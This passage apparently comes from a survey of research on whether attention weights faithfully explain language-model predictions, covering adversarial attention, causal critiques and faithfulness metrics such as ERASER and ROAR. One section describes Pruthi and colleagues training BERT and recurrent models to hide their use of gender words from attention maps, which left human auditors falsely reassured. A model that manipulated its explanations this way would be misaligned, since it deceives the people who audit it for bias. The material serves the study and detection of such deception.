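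Equal weights reduced performance far more in tasks with two texts and in translation, by about half even when the model had trained with them. Accuracy on the sentence pairs of SNLI fell to 33.9%, which is chance level, because a model with equal weights has no access to the second sentence. In translation, equal weights give the decoder the same average of the source sentence at every step, so it again relies on the single fixed vector that Bahdanau and colleagues had introduced attention to replace. On a set of English–German image captions, the BLEU score fell from 31.3 to 20.9.

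Vashishth and colleagues explain the contrast by comparing single-text attention to a gate. A gate computes f(X) ⊙ σ(g(X)), where X is the input, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1. Attention over one text has this form if softmax replaces σ and f returns its input unchanged. Attention over two texts does not, because the weights also depend on the other text. Vashishth and colleagues conclude that single-text weights do not reflect the reasoning behind a prediction.

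That conclusion seems too strong, because a gate still determines what gets through. One of their own examples is the review "This is a great movie. Too bad it is not available on home video", in which "great", "too" and "bad" received the largest weights. The model seems to let through the words that bear on the verdict, with the next layer determining whether they count as positive or negative. A map like this could correctly show which words the model used without showing why it classified the review as it did.

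### Ordinary variation and trained adversaries

A divergence of 0.6 between two attention maps is hard to judge without knowing how much maps differ between ordinary training runs. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values and compared their maps. The maps stayed close on the film-review sentences but varied widely on records of patients without diabetes. The very different maps that a deliberate search found for those records are therefore less impressive. This defence of attention is hardly reassuring, though, because a doctor who looks at one of these maps might see different words highlighted if the hospital retrained the same model.

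The most demanding test answers the complaint about weights that no model would produce. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained an entire second model to copy the outputs of the first while attending to different words. For each text, training minimised

L = TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

where ŷ is the output, α the attention map, b the original or "base" model, and a the new "adversarial" one. TVD is the total variation distance between the outputs, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the maps, and λ sets how strongly training rewards a different map. The same parameters had to work for every text, so the adversary could no longer pick convenient weights for each one.

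The results for the long film reviews show the trade-off. Divergence here is the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the base model's maps.

| λ | Average divergence of maps | Average change in output | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.043 | 0.011 | 0.906 |
| 0.0004 | 0.202 | 0.015 | 0.906 |
| 0.0008 | 0.405 | 0.014 | 0.906 |
| 0.001 | 0.615 | 0.022 | 0.905 |
| 0.005 | 0.691 | 0.038 | 0.888 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter plotted the change in output against the divergence of the maps. A concave curve, which rises steeply at the start, would mean that even a modest departure from the original map changes the output substantially, which would support attention as an explanation. A convex curve, which stays flat at first and rises late, would mean that the map can change considerably with little effect on the output. Most of the curves were convex. Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge that this supports the claim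 that attention is easy to manipulate, but they call the effect in Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search "a considerable exaggeration", because that search reached large divergences with much smaller changes in output.

For the film reviews, that phrase looks too strong. When a model was trained only to copy the base model's outputs, its outputs still differed by 0.011 on average, and raising the divergence between the attention maps to 0.615 added only another 0.011. For the film-review sentences, changing the attention affected the outputs even less. On the diabetes records, however, the adversary kept its F1 of 0.775 at a divergence of 0.409 but fell to 0.690 at 0.646, and for patients with diabetes the curve was nearly concave. Predictions for this same group had changed when Jain and Wallace shuffled the attention weights.

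One result in these experiments favours attention. With λ at 0, training rewarded the second model only for matching outputs, and on all four datasets its maps stayed close to the originals, with average divergences between 0.04 and 0.10. Very different maps are possible, but in these runs the models didn't learn them unless they were trained to. Even the adversaries, which were trained to produce different maps, had less freedom than the search. For a review containing "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch", the search had moved all the weight to one word, while the trained adversary still gave several words more than 0.1 each. The original map and both alternatives came with a predicted probability above 0.998 that the review was positive.

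A trained adversary is also a different model, with its own encoder and hidden states. Faithfulness concerns how a particular model reached its output. Two models can reach the same output in different ways, so each map might be faithful to its own model. The adversary therefore shows that the outputs don't determine the map, but not that the original map misdescribes the original model. Jain and Wallace's substitution was cruder, but it changed the attention of the model whose map was in question.

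### Lending the weights to a simpler model

If the learned weights are arbitrary, they should not help another model. Wiegreffe and Pinter tested this with a simple network that processes each word without information from its neighbours. They combined the network's results for each word using fixed weights from various sources, during both training and testing. The table gives the F1 scores. The adversaries in the last row were trained with λ set to 0.001.

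| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the word-level model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Base recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the word-level model did better with the base model's weights than with weights it learned itself. On the film reviews, it did much worse with the adversary's weights than with equal ones. Its F1 with the adversary's weights was 0.700, and calling every review positive would score 0.67, so it had learned almost nothing useful. The adversary itself scored 0.905. The comparison is less clear on the diabetes records, because the adversary had already lost accuracy there.

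Anaemia is the exception, because the adversary's weights did as well as the originals. Wiegreffe and Pinter suggest that a few informative words in these records are hard to avoid, and note that the adversary's maps were closer to the base model's than on the other datasets. But the divergence was about 0.58, compared with 0.62 for the long film reviews, which seems a small difference to explain such a different result. A more important reason may be that the task is hard to do badly on, since equal weights already scored 0.873.

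Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that trained attention captures something meaningful about how words relate to the label, and that an adversary cannot easily fake it. This is good evidence that the weights are not arbitrary, but weaker evidence of faithfulness, because the test measures whether the weights are useful to a different, word-level model. A recurrent network could put its largest weights on informative words while the information that decides its output is in other hidden states. The weights also come from a network that has processed the whole text. In "not good", the network could give "good" a small weight, and the word-level model would then benefit from context it never received as input.

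### Is changing the weights a fair experiment?

Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020), in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, agree with Jain and Wallace that attention is not explanation but reject their argument for it. They rely on the philosopher James Woodward's theory of causal explanation, in which a good explanation shows what would have happened if the factors it cites had been different. Finding this out requires a "surgical" intervention, which changes one factor while holding fixed anything else that could affect the outcome by another path. For instance, if A affects C both directly and through B, measuring the direct effect requires holding B constant.

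Grimsley and colleagues argue that nobody can intervene on attention in this way, because attention is one part of a larger system and takes its input from the layers before it. They call causal explanations based on attention maps "causal fake news" and conclude that attention weights alone cannot causally explain what a model does, whatever the experiments find.

This seems wrong about the experiment itself. Jain and Wallace changed only the weights and kept the hidden states fixed. It is hard to think of a more precise intervention on a neural network. An intervention in Woodward's sense is also supposed to cut a factor off from its usual causes, as an engineer does when turning a valve by hand to see what it controls. The same point weakens Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection about detached weights. Substituting weights the model would never have produced is still a reasonable way to test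 whether the output depends on where the attention goes.

The objection is still partly valid, since unusual weights could give the final layer a mixture of hidden states unlike any in its training. In these small models, however, the mixture is always a weighted average of hidden states from the same text, which limits how unusual it can be.

Grimsley and colleagues make a stronger argument about words. Changing a word changes both the hidden states and the attention weights, so an experiment that changes only the weights can't establish how the word affected the output. They also point out that an alternative attention map may reflect a real causal relationship even if people find it odd.

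They recommend that researchers look for non-causal explanations. One of their examples is the Königsberg bridge puzzle, where the layout of the bridges explains why no walk can cross each of them exactly once. Explanations of this kind may well reveal general facts about neural networks, but it is hard to see how a patient could use one to learn which line of a medical record led to a diagnosis.

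### Do the weights find the informative hidden states?

In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) looked at hidden states instead of words, and asked whether attention picks out the ones that carry the most information about the output. They measured this with mutual information, which is zero if knowing one quantity doesn't help you predict another, and grows the more it helps.

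They pooled the most heavily weighted hidden state from every test text and estimated the mutual information between these states and the model's outputs. They repeated this for the second most heavily weighted states, and so on down the ranking. They then compared the ranking by weight with the ranking by mutual information, using a version of Kendall's tau that counts mistakes near the top more heavily.

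The two orders agreed well for a recurrent encoder with Bahdanau's scoring function, with an average tau of 0.92. Across all encoders, the average was 0.80 with Bahdanau's function but only 0.45 with a scoring function based on the dot product, the operation that transformers use. The ranking was also unreliable when the weights were close together.

Wen and colleagues also froze the hidden states and trained a new attention layer from scratch, and agreement stayed the same or improved slightly. When they froze the attention weights and trained everything else, agreement dropped on every dataset, by as much as 1.70 on the easiest bAbI task. The attention layer therefore seems to learn where the information is.

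They also trained adversaries with Wiegreffe and Pinter's method. On the seven text-classification datasets, tau fell by at most 0.09. On AG News it fell by 0.05, although the adversary's maps diverged from the originals by 0.664 on average, close to the maximum. Two nearly opposite maps can thus both point to informative hidden states, each in its own model. Perhaps many hidden states in a recurrent network carry the same information, or the adversary's encoder stored that information at different positions.

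Either possibility could also explain why the adversaries' weights were such poor guides for the word-level model. The weights may have pointed to the right hidden states but the wrong words. The two studies are only loosely comparable, because Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the adversaries for the word-level test with a larger λ than Wen and colleagues used on any of the four shared datasets.

Pooling by rank shows how attention behaves across a dataset, but it can't show whether the map for any single text is reliable. Wen and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not connected the hidden states back to the input words. When they tried to train adversaries for question answering and sentence-pair tasks, the method failed to produce different maps. This fits Vashishth and colleagues' finding that attention matters more in those tasks, though a better method might produce them.

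### Which disagreements are about facts?

The two sides disagree less about the facts than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter found the experiments on correlation with other measures "convincing", although later researchers questioned whether such correlations prove anything about faithfulness. Wiegreffe and Pinter also confirmed that, for some classification tasks, whole models can have very different attention and nearly the same outputs. They write that this should give pause to anyone who looks to attention for "one true, faithful interpretation". The remaining factual questions are how different the maps can become, on which tasks, and how much accuracy is lost.

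Bibal and colleagues found that later studies often test attention on only one or two tasks and use different architectures, which makes these questions hard to settle. In AIhub's *explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves warn against "a one-size-fits-all stance" and advise researchers to test attention separately for each task.

Whether an explanation must be unique depends on how "explanation" is defined. Wiegreffe and Pinter cite definitions by Cynthia Rudin and Mark Riedl that require an explanation to be a plausible reconstruction of a decision, but not necessarily an accurate one. By those definitions, a second map doesn't discredit the first, and the right test is to ask people whether they find the explanation convincing. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that Jain and Wallace's demand for a unique map makes sense under a stricter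 definition, which requires understanding how the model gets from its inputs to its outputs.

According to Bibal and colleagues, Jacovi and Goldberg trace the dispute to different assumptions about faithfulness. Jain and Wallace reason about a single prediction and assume that the same decision should have the same explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter reason about whole models and accept a rival explanation only if a trained model would produce it. Bibal and colleagues add that faithfulness comes in degrees, so the question "is attention explanation?" may not have a yes-or-no answer.

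The looser definition is of little use to someone who needs to know why a system made a decision, such as the judge in Jacovi and Goldberg's example. Even under the stricter definition, a second map refutes less than Jain and Wallace's title implies. It shows that, with the hidden states fixed, the output didn't require the original attention weights. The model may still have drawn mostly on the hidden state at "waste", and an engineer tracing the computation might want to know that. An auditor who plans to delete "women" from a set of biographies needs to know whether the output would change, and a large attention weight is not enough to show that.

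## How can a model depend on words it barely attends to?

A model's output can depend on a word that gets little attention, just as it may not depend on a word that gets a lot. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained models that need gender words to reach their accuracy but give those words almost no attention. An auditor checking a hiring model with this behavior for gender bias could be falsely reassured by an attention map with no highlighting on "she" or "Mr".

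### Gender words with almost no attention

Pruthi and colleagues used biographies of surgeons and other physicians, two occupations with similar vocabulary, from De-Arteaga and colleagues' dataset. Over 80% of the surgeons were men. To make gender an even stronger clue, they kept only a tenth of the female surgeons and male physicians. They then trained BERT to tell the occupations apart, once normally and once while also discouraging attention to words such as "he", "she" and "Ms".

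In the normal model, the head that attended most to gender words gave them 99.7% of its attention. In the altered model, every head gave them less than 0.001%, yet accuracy stayed near 97%. With the gender words anonymised, accuracy was 95.0%, which is about what a model relying only on other clues should score. The altered model did better than that, so it was apparently still using the gender words.

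The gap of two percentage points is small, about 110 of the 5,037 test biographies. In another task, which gives clearer evidence, the researchers labelled Wikipedia biographies as male or female purely by their pronouns. BERT classified 72.8% correctly with the pronouns anonymised and 100% with the pronouns left in. The altered model still got 99.8% right, although each head gave the pronouns less than 0.0001% of its attention.

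This goes further than Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversaries, whose attention maps might each have been faithful to their own model. Here a model's attention map misrepresents the model itself. Nobody replaced the weights after training, so the objection to Jain and Wallace's substituted weights doesn't apply.

Habacker, Harrison and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Reproducing Learning to Deceive With Attention-Based Explanations*, repeated the experiments with five training runs each and confirmed the main result. But in their normal BERT models for the occupation task, the top head gave gender words about 65% of its attention, not 99.7%. They also learned from the original researchers that the figures cover only the last of BERT's twelve layers, so an auditor who looked at the earlier layers might have found plenty of attention on gender words.

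### What people concluded from the maps

Pruthi and colleagues also showed attention maps to three graduate students who knew nothing about the work. The maps came from recurrent models, all about 96% accurate at the occupation task. Each student saw 50 examples per type of map and judged whether gender had influenced each prediction. They answered yes for 66% of the predictions with the original maps and for none with the altered maps.

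After each set, the students rated from 1 to 4 how well the highlighted words captured what drove the predictions. The original maps averaged 3.00 and the altered ones 2.67, a difference of one point in total across the three raters. Maps from an adversary trained by Wiegreffe and Pinter's method also hid the role of gender, but they scored only 1.00 because they usually put all the weight on a single uninformative word. The altered maps still highlighted relevant words such as "medicine", which made them plausible as well as unfaithful.

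Habacker and colleagues chose not to repeat this study because they thought its sample was too small. Three students are too few to estimate what share of auditors would be fooled, but they agreed almost perfectly with one another. The result is also hardly surprising, because a map that doesn't highlight gender words gives people no reason to suspect that the model relies on them.

### Two ways around a small weight

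A small attention weight limits how much of one hidden state enters the context vector. The word at that position can still affect the output if other hidden states contain information about it, or if its own hidden state has a very large norm.

Recurrent encoders pass information from word to word before attention acts, so a model can easily use a word it barely attends to through the hidden states of nearby words. To test this, Pruthi and colleagues set the attention on gender words to zero in the altered recurrent model for the pronoun task. It still classified over 99% of the biographies correctly, so neighbouring hidden states must have contained the gender information. When they did the same to a model with no encoder, accuracy fell to about 50%, the level of guessing.

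The same thing happened when models had to output a sequence of symbols in reverse order, a task where it is obvious which input symbol each output depends on. The altered models gave that symbol 0.01% of their attention, down from 94.1%, and still got 99.8% of the output right. Some altered maps in these experiments were off by one or two positions because the model attended to a neighbour whose hidden state held a copy of the symbol it needed. Such a map correctly shows which hidden states the model drew on, and is misleading only if read as a map of the words.

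The model without an encoder used the second route. Its attention to the pronouns fell from 99.2% to 0.8%, but it still classified 99.2% of the biographies correctly. During training, the vectors for the gender words had grown much longer. In a weighted sum, a vector with a weight of 0.008 contributes as much as one with a weight of 0.8 if it is 100 times as long. The attention map is therefore misleading even about how much each vector contributes, because a weight doesn't show the length of the vector it multiplies. Pruthi and colleagues saw no such growth in the recurrent model, which didn't need it, but vector length also matters in ordinary transformers.

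Neither route fully explains the BERT result. In all twelve layers, the researchers had blocked gender words and other words from exchanging information, but a special marker at the start of the text could still attend to every word. BERT's classifier reads that marker's final vector. The altered training restricted attention only in the last layer, so the marker had probably picked up the gender information earlier.

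Something similar seems to happen in unaltered models. Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models*, studied search models that score documents against a query. They ran each model on two versions of a document that differed only in gender, copied internal values from one run into the other, and measured how much the score changed. In a model that reads such a marker, the gendered words mattered less in later layers while the marker mattered more. Chen and colleagues think the information may have moved from the words to the marker. They found no such shift in a model that averages all positions instead.

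### Does this happen without manipulation?

Pruthi and colleagues' normally trained models did attend to gender words. The recurrent model gave these words 50.3% of its attention in the occupation task and 96.8% in the pronoun task, so an auditor would have noticed the words.

The result was different in another of their tasks, where models read recommendation letters for graduate school and predicted whether the student was admitted. Each letter ended with the student's rank and percentile. Including these raised the normal recurrent model's accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%, but they received only 4.9% of its attention. That is more than their 1.6% share of the text, and perhaps only a few decisions depended on them. Still, someone looking at a map of average attention could easily overlook the most useful part of the letter.

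Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, provide more direct evidence of mixing in ordinary recurrent models. For each word, they calculated the probability the model would give if all its attention were on that word's hidden state. In one film-review sentence, most words gave nearly the same probability as the whole sentence. Across correctly classified texts, the average was 0.71 for film-review sentences and 0.89 for news articles classified as business or world news. A neutral word should be near 0.5, so the hidden states of many unimportant words must already have contained much of the information needed to classify the text.

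Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, used gradients to measure how many input words influence each hidden state. Their scale runs from 0, if a single word has all the influence, to 1, if all words have equal influence. Ordinary recurrent models scored between 0.71 and 0.93 on three datasets, and transformers between 0.48 and 0.76. The scores stayed fairly high, at 0.46 to 0.91, with a form of attention that sets many weights to exactly zero. Zeroing weights makes an attention map look cleaner, but each highlighted position still stands for a mixture of words.

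This may be why attention often goes to tokens that mean little. Mohankumar and colleagues, who had found that recurrent hidden states are very similar to one another, also added up attention by part of speech. Punctuation made up only about 11% of the tokens but received 28.6% of the attention in Yelp reviews and 34.0% in Amazon reviews. If these hidden states summarise the surrounding text, as the researchers suspect, an adjective could determine how the model classifies a review by way of a full stop's hidden state.

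Another explanation, from Bai, Liang and colleagues' *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* (2020), is that the weights themselves can carry information to later layers. For instance, a model could attend to a comma in positive film reviews and a full stop in negative ones. The next layer could then classify the review by which mark had the weight, even though neither mark describes the film.

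The opposite mismatch, attention to a word that the output hardly needs, occurs in recent language models built for translation. *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) examines sentences where "he" or "she" determines the gender of a profession in the target language. Switching off the heads that attended most to the pronoun disrupted feminine forms but left masculine ones largely unaffected, probably because the models choose masculine forms by default. When the English gave no clue to gender, one of the models did so in about 90% of cases. The study used attention only to select heads for testing, since the weights alone couldn't show which heads mattered.

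### Can training keep hidden states closer to their words?

If mixing is the problem, a model that mixes less should have more informative attention maps, as Serrano and Smith's comparison of encoders suggested. Mohankumar and colleagues penalized similar hidden states, which made the model's outputs more sensitive to shuffled attention weights. The penalty also reduced attention to punctuation, to 3.1% on the Yelp reviews and 13.8% on the Amazon reviews. On several datasets, erasing hidden states in order of attention changed the model's decision much sooner with the penalty than without it.

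They also trained a separate program to find a small set of words from which the model could still predict almost as accurately. The share of attention on those words rose from 28% to 76% in tweets about drug side effects, but only from 35% to 40% in the Amazon reviews.

Fifteen computer science graduates then compared maps from the ordinary and the more diverse models, without needing to know how either model worked. They preferred the diverse model's map for 62% of the sentence pairs, 72% of the Yelp reviews and 99% of the easiest bAbI puzzles. These preferences are evidence only of plausibility. The erasure results are more informative about faithfulness, but they concern hidden states, which can differ from one another while each still contains information from other words. A model without context does badly on the easiest bAbI puzzles, but the diverse model answered them all correctly,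 so its encoder must still have been linking people to places before attention acted.

Tutek and Šnajder tried to tie each hidden state to its own word. One method, which they call tying, penalises the squared distance between a word's hidden state and its input vector. Another hides some words during training and has the encoder predict them as an extra task. The table shows F1 as a percentage and how many points it fell when they shuffled the trained attention weights.

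| Task | Ordinary model | With tying | With word prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 84.2 (−5.0) | 83.5 (−18.0) | 82.8 (−15.6) |
| Business or world news | 95.9 (−3.9) | 95.0 (−14.6) | 95.2 (−6.6) |
| Hockey or baseball | 90.9 (−14.1) | 91.4 (−43.2) | 91.5 (−66.0) |
| Long film reviews | 88.3 (−13.4) | 87.1 (−43.3) | 87.5 (−26.5) |
| Anaemia | 92.4 (−22.4) | 91.3 (−27.6) | 89.7 (−37.7) |

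Tying lowered F1 by at most 1.2 points and made the outputs depend much more on how attention was distributed. On the news articles, the average probability from a single word's hidden state also fell from 0.89 to 0.62, so fewer words could determine the output on their own.

A simpler remedy, attaching each word's input vector to its hidden state, made little difference to the shuffling test results except on the hockey and baseball posts. This suggests that a remedy also has to reduce how much each hidden state contains about the other words, as well as help it retain its own.

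Tutek and Šnajder say these results support attention as a faithful explanation, which goes a little too far. As with Vashishth and colleagues' shuffling results, a large drop doesn't show that the most heavily weighted words were the ones that mattered. Tutek and Šnajder also define a faithful map as one that favours words a human reader would consider relevant, which Jacovi and Goldberg would call plausibility, not faithfulness. Tutek and Šnajder describe their remedy as "by no means foolproof" and note that most of the datasets don't record which words people consider decisive.

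They also ran a preliminary test with deeper encoders. On the hockey and baseball posts, shuffling the ordinary model's attention weights lowered its score by 14.1 points with one recurrent layer, 5.6 with two and zero with three. Tying still helped there, as shuffling lowered the tied model's score by 39.3 points at three layers. On the long film reviews, its effect shrank with depth, from 43.3 points with one layer to 21.3 with three.

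## How can the faithfulness of an explanation be tested?

Researchers have tested attention by shuffling the weights, erasing them, replacing them and comparing them with gradients, and the results don't always agree. Researchers have no known correct explanation to check these results against. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that anyone who already knew which features mattered to a model would not need to estimate their importance. Each test therefore relies on an assumption about how a faithful explanation would behave, and the result means little if that assumption is wrong.

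### Why people can't supply the answer

When annotators mark the words that justify a verdict, they show why a person would reach it, which may not be why the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore exclude human judgement from tests of faithfulness, and they exclude correct labels for the same reason. Suppose a classifier calls a sarcastic review positive because it contains the word "brilliant". A faithful explanation would highlight "brilliant", but an annotator who knows the review is negative would mark other words. A test that compared the two would penalise the explanation for revealing the model's mistake.

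*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) compiled seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each answer, to measure plausibility and faithfulness separately. One method it tested was LIME, which deletes random sets of words from a text and fits a simple formula to the resulting changes in output. On film reviews, attention matched the human marks better than LIME did, scoring 0.417 to LIME's 0.280, where 1 is a perfect match. But deleting the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the probability of the predicted class by 0.187 on average, while deleting the most attended words lowered it by only 0.129. Anyone choosing between the two by agreement with the human marks would have picked the method whose words affected the output less.

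### Three assumptions

Jacovi and Goldberg sorted the existing tests by the assumptions behind them, without endorsing any of the three they found.

The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, researchers can reject an explanation method that gives different explanations for two models with the same outputs. Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversaries could be used against attention in this way. If the explanation is itself a small model, such as a list of rules, researchers can also check how often the rules lead to the original model's decisions. But two models can reach the same output in different ways, just as one person may work out 12 × 15 by repeated addition and another by adding 120 and 60.

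The prediction assumption is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, if an explanation changes a great deal while the input and output hardly change, that is evidence that the explanation is unfaithful. The test is hard to apply to text because words can't change by tiny amounts. It can also count against faithful explanations. A loan model might reject one applicant because their income is just under its limit, and reject a nearly identical applicant, whose income is just over the limit, because of high debts. Faithful explanations of these two decisions would have little in common.

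The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. Under this assumption, a map with one score per word can count as an explanation, and researchers can test it by deleting the highest-scoring words. In "not good", however, the contribution of "good" depends on "not", so no single score for "good" fully describes its role.

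Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any method will meet such standards on every input. They argue that a readable explanation loses information because it is simpler than the model, and so must depart from the model's reasoning somewhere. This doesn't quite follow, because an explanation can leave out details without being wrong. For example, "The model relied mostly on the word 'waste'" could be a true description of many different computations. But they are right that researchers can nearly always find a counterexample, and that one counterexample is little evidence of whether a method is useful.

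They propose measuring degrees of faithfulness instead. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering, or only for some kinds of input within one task, or even only for a single decision. They leave open how to measure faithfulness and how much is enough. A judge would presumably need a more faithful explanation than an engineer looking for bugs would. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) likewise treats explanations as approximations and concludes that no single metric is enough for all tasks and applications.

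### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The two most common measures of faithfulness for highlighted words come from *ERASER*. Let p(x) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class for the full text x, and let r be the words that an explanation calls important. Then

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

Suppose a model calls a review negative with probability 0.90, and the explanation ranks "dreadful" first. Removing that word lowers the probability to 0.55, a drop of 0.35, which is the comprehensiveness score. Keeping only that word gives a probability of 0.80, a drop of 0.10, which is the sufficiency score. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness. Despite its name, sufficiency should be low, because the important words alone should nearly reproduce the prediction.

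An explanation can do well on sufficiency and badly on comprehensiveness. Suppose it cites only "dreadful" as the reason for a negative verdict, but the review also contains "awful". Deleting "dreadful" might change almost nothing, while "dreadful" alone would still be enough for the verdict. These scores are reasonable, since the explanation has found one adequate reason and missed the other.

Serrano and Smith erased attention weights. Deleting a word from the text is a more thorough test because it also removes everything that the encoder would have copied from that word into other hidden states.

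DeYoung and colleagues scored a ranking of all the words by deleting the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% and averaging the changes. The table gives comprehensiveness for models that combine BERT, a recurrent layer and attention.

| Task | Attention | Gradients | LIME | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| Checking claims | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
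| Reading comprehension | 0.036 | 0.077 | 0.213 | 0.029 |
| Common-sense questions | 0.080 | 0.124 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
| Sentence pairs | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 | 0.081 |

Attention was clearly better than a random order only on the film reviews. On the sentence pairs, it was worse than random at sufficiency, as keeping only the most attended words lowered the probability by 0.583, compared with 0.487 for random words. LIME did best throughout, but a test that deletes words favours it because LIME calculates its scores from the effects of deleting words.

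### Inputs the model has never met

Deleting "waste" from "what a waste of time" leaves "what a of time", which a model trained on whole sentences has probably never processed. If the model's output changes, the cause might be the missing information or the unfamiliar wording.

Hooker and colleagues showed how large the second effect can be, using an image classifier that was 76.68% accurate on ordinary photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with a neutral colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new model trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still contained most of the information needed, and the original model failed largely because it had not been trained on such images.

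Their remedy, called ROAR (for "remove and retrain"), deletes from both the training and the test images the features that an explanation ranks highest, then trains new models from scratch and measures how far accuracy falls. They also tried it on artificial data with 16 features, deliberately ranking the only four informative ones last. Without retraining, deleting the useless features still lowered accuracy quickly, so the worst possible ranking looked like a good one. Accuracy held when they retrained the models, until they began deleting the informative features. On three large image datasets, the basic attribution methods they tested did no better than random rankings when measured by ROAR.

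Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that retraining introduces its own problem, because the new model is not the one that produced the explanation. If the original model relied on "dreadful", a model retrained without that word can learn to use "awful" instead, and accuracy won't fall even though the explanation was right.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that ROAR scores can also improve when an explanation has not become more faithful. They blurred attribution maps before using them to select pixels for deletion. Blurring can't add information about the model, yet it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons with one kind of blur and 74 of 81 with another. The likely reason is that blurred maps delete pixels in patches, and neighbouring pixels can't make up for a missing patch as they can for scattered missing pixels. On photographs of birds, deleting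 half the pixels at random left accuracy at 71%, while deleting one random rectangle of the same area cut it to 28%.

A good ROAR score therefore shows that the deleted features carried information about the label that the remaining ones couldn't replace. An explanation could score well by highlighting features that are useful in the data, even if the original model didn't use them. These experiments concern images, but the logic also applies to text. An auditor can't determine whether a particular hiring model relies on gender by testing what a different model can learn.

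Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, avoid the second model by training the first to handle gaps in the text. For each task, they trained RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on batches in which half the texts had a random share of their words, from none to all, replaced with a placeholder. This did not reduce accuracy on ordinary text across 16 datasets. When the placeholder replaced every word, normally trained models did worse than always guessing the most common label, which suggests that the gaps themselves disrupted their predictions. The new models did not fall below that baseline. A statistical comparison of the new models' internal vectors also found that masked texts generally produced vectors similar to those for ordinary text.

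With such a model, the test masks the top-ranked words in steps, recalculating the ranking after each step, and compares the loss in performance with that from random masking. The score is 0 if the ranking is no better than random, and 100 if performance immediately drops to its level on fully masked text. On single-sentence film reviews, one version of the gradient method scored 40 and leave-one-out importance scored 171. Scores above 100 are possible because masking only the words that support the right answer can push the model towards the wrong one. Another common method, which multiplies the gradient by the input, scored −12 in its signed version, which is worse than random.

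Most of the nine methods did better than random masking in most cases, although attention was not among them. Leave-one-out importance, like LIME, has an advantage because it uses the same operation as the test. The larger limitation is that a developer has to train the model this way before anyone can test it. Madsen and colleagues also used models that fill in missing words, leaving for future work those that generate text from left to right.

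### Attribution methods disagree with one another

The measures that Jain and Wallace compared with attention mostly agreed with one another, but such agreement doesn't extend to transformers. *Order in the Court* compared LIME with several methods based on gradients or similar calculations. The average correlation (Kendall's tau) between them was 0.43 for a recurrent model but 0.11 for DistilBERT, a small transformer. On single-sentence film reviews, the correlation between two of the methods, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, was 0.87 for the recurrent model and 0.05 for DistilBERT.

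*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a BERT sentiment classifier. One gradient method scored the word "eastwood" as the most important in its sentence, two other methods scored it lowest, and a fourth put it in the middle. A developer who suspected that the model was judging films by the people in them could not tell from these scores whether it was.

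Two methods of ranking features can disagree without either being wrong, because they may measure different things. Suppose a model's score is 10a + b, and for one input a is 0 and b is 5. Gradients rank a first, because a small change in a moves the score ten times as much as the same change in b. Setting each feature to zero in turn ranks b first, because a is already 0 and only the change to b affects the score.

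*Order in the Court* adds that a task may have many equally faithful rankings. If two words together show that one sentence contradicts another, there may be no fact about which word matters more. The paper recommends that researchers stop using agreement as a test unless they know the true ranking.

### Scores that reward keeping more words

Zhao and Shan proposed a gentler alternative to deleting the top-ranked words. Their sufficiency test keeps each word with a probability equal to its importance score and sets the vectors of the other words to zero. Their comprehensiveness test removes each word with that same probability. They then measure how much the model's next-word probabilities change.

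Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, noticed that a method can do well on sufficiency by giving high scores to everything. On film reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average, while most gradient methods kept about 20. The random scores got 0.132 for sufficiency, where higher is better in this version of the measure, and none of the established methods in the comparison got more than 0.089.

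Huang and Chan correct for this by raising all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen so that every method keeps the same share of words. For example, taking the square roots of 0.81 and 0.25 gives 0.9 and 0.5, which raises the average from 0.53 to 0.70. The ranking of the words doesn't change. Huang and Chan repeated this for shares from 5% to 95% and averaged the results. Random scores then came last on sufficiency for both models they tested, as they should.

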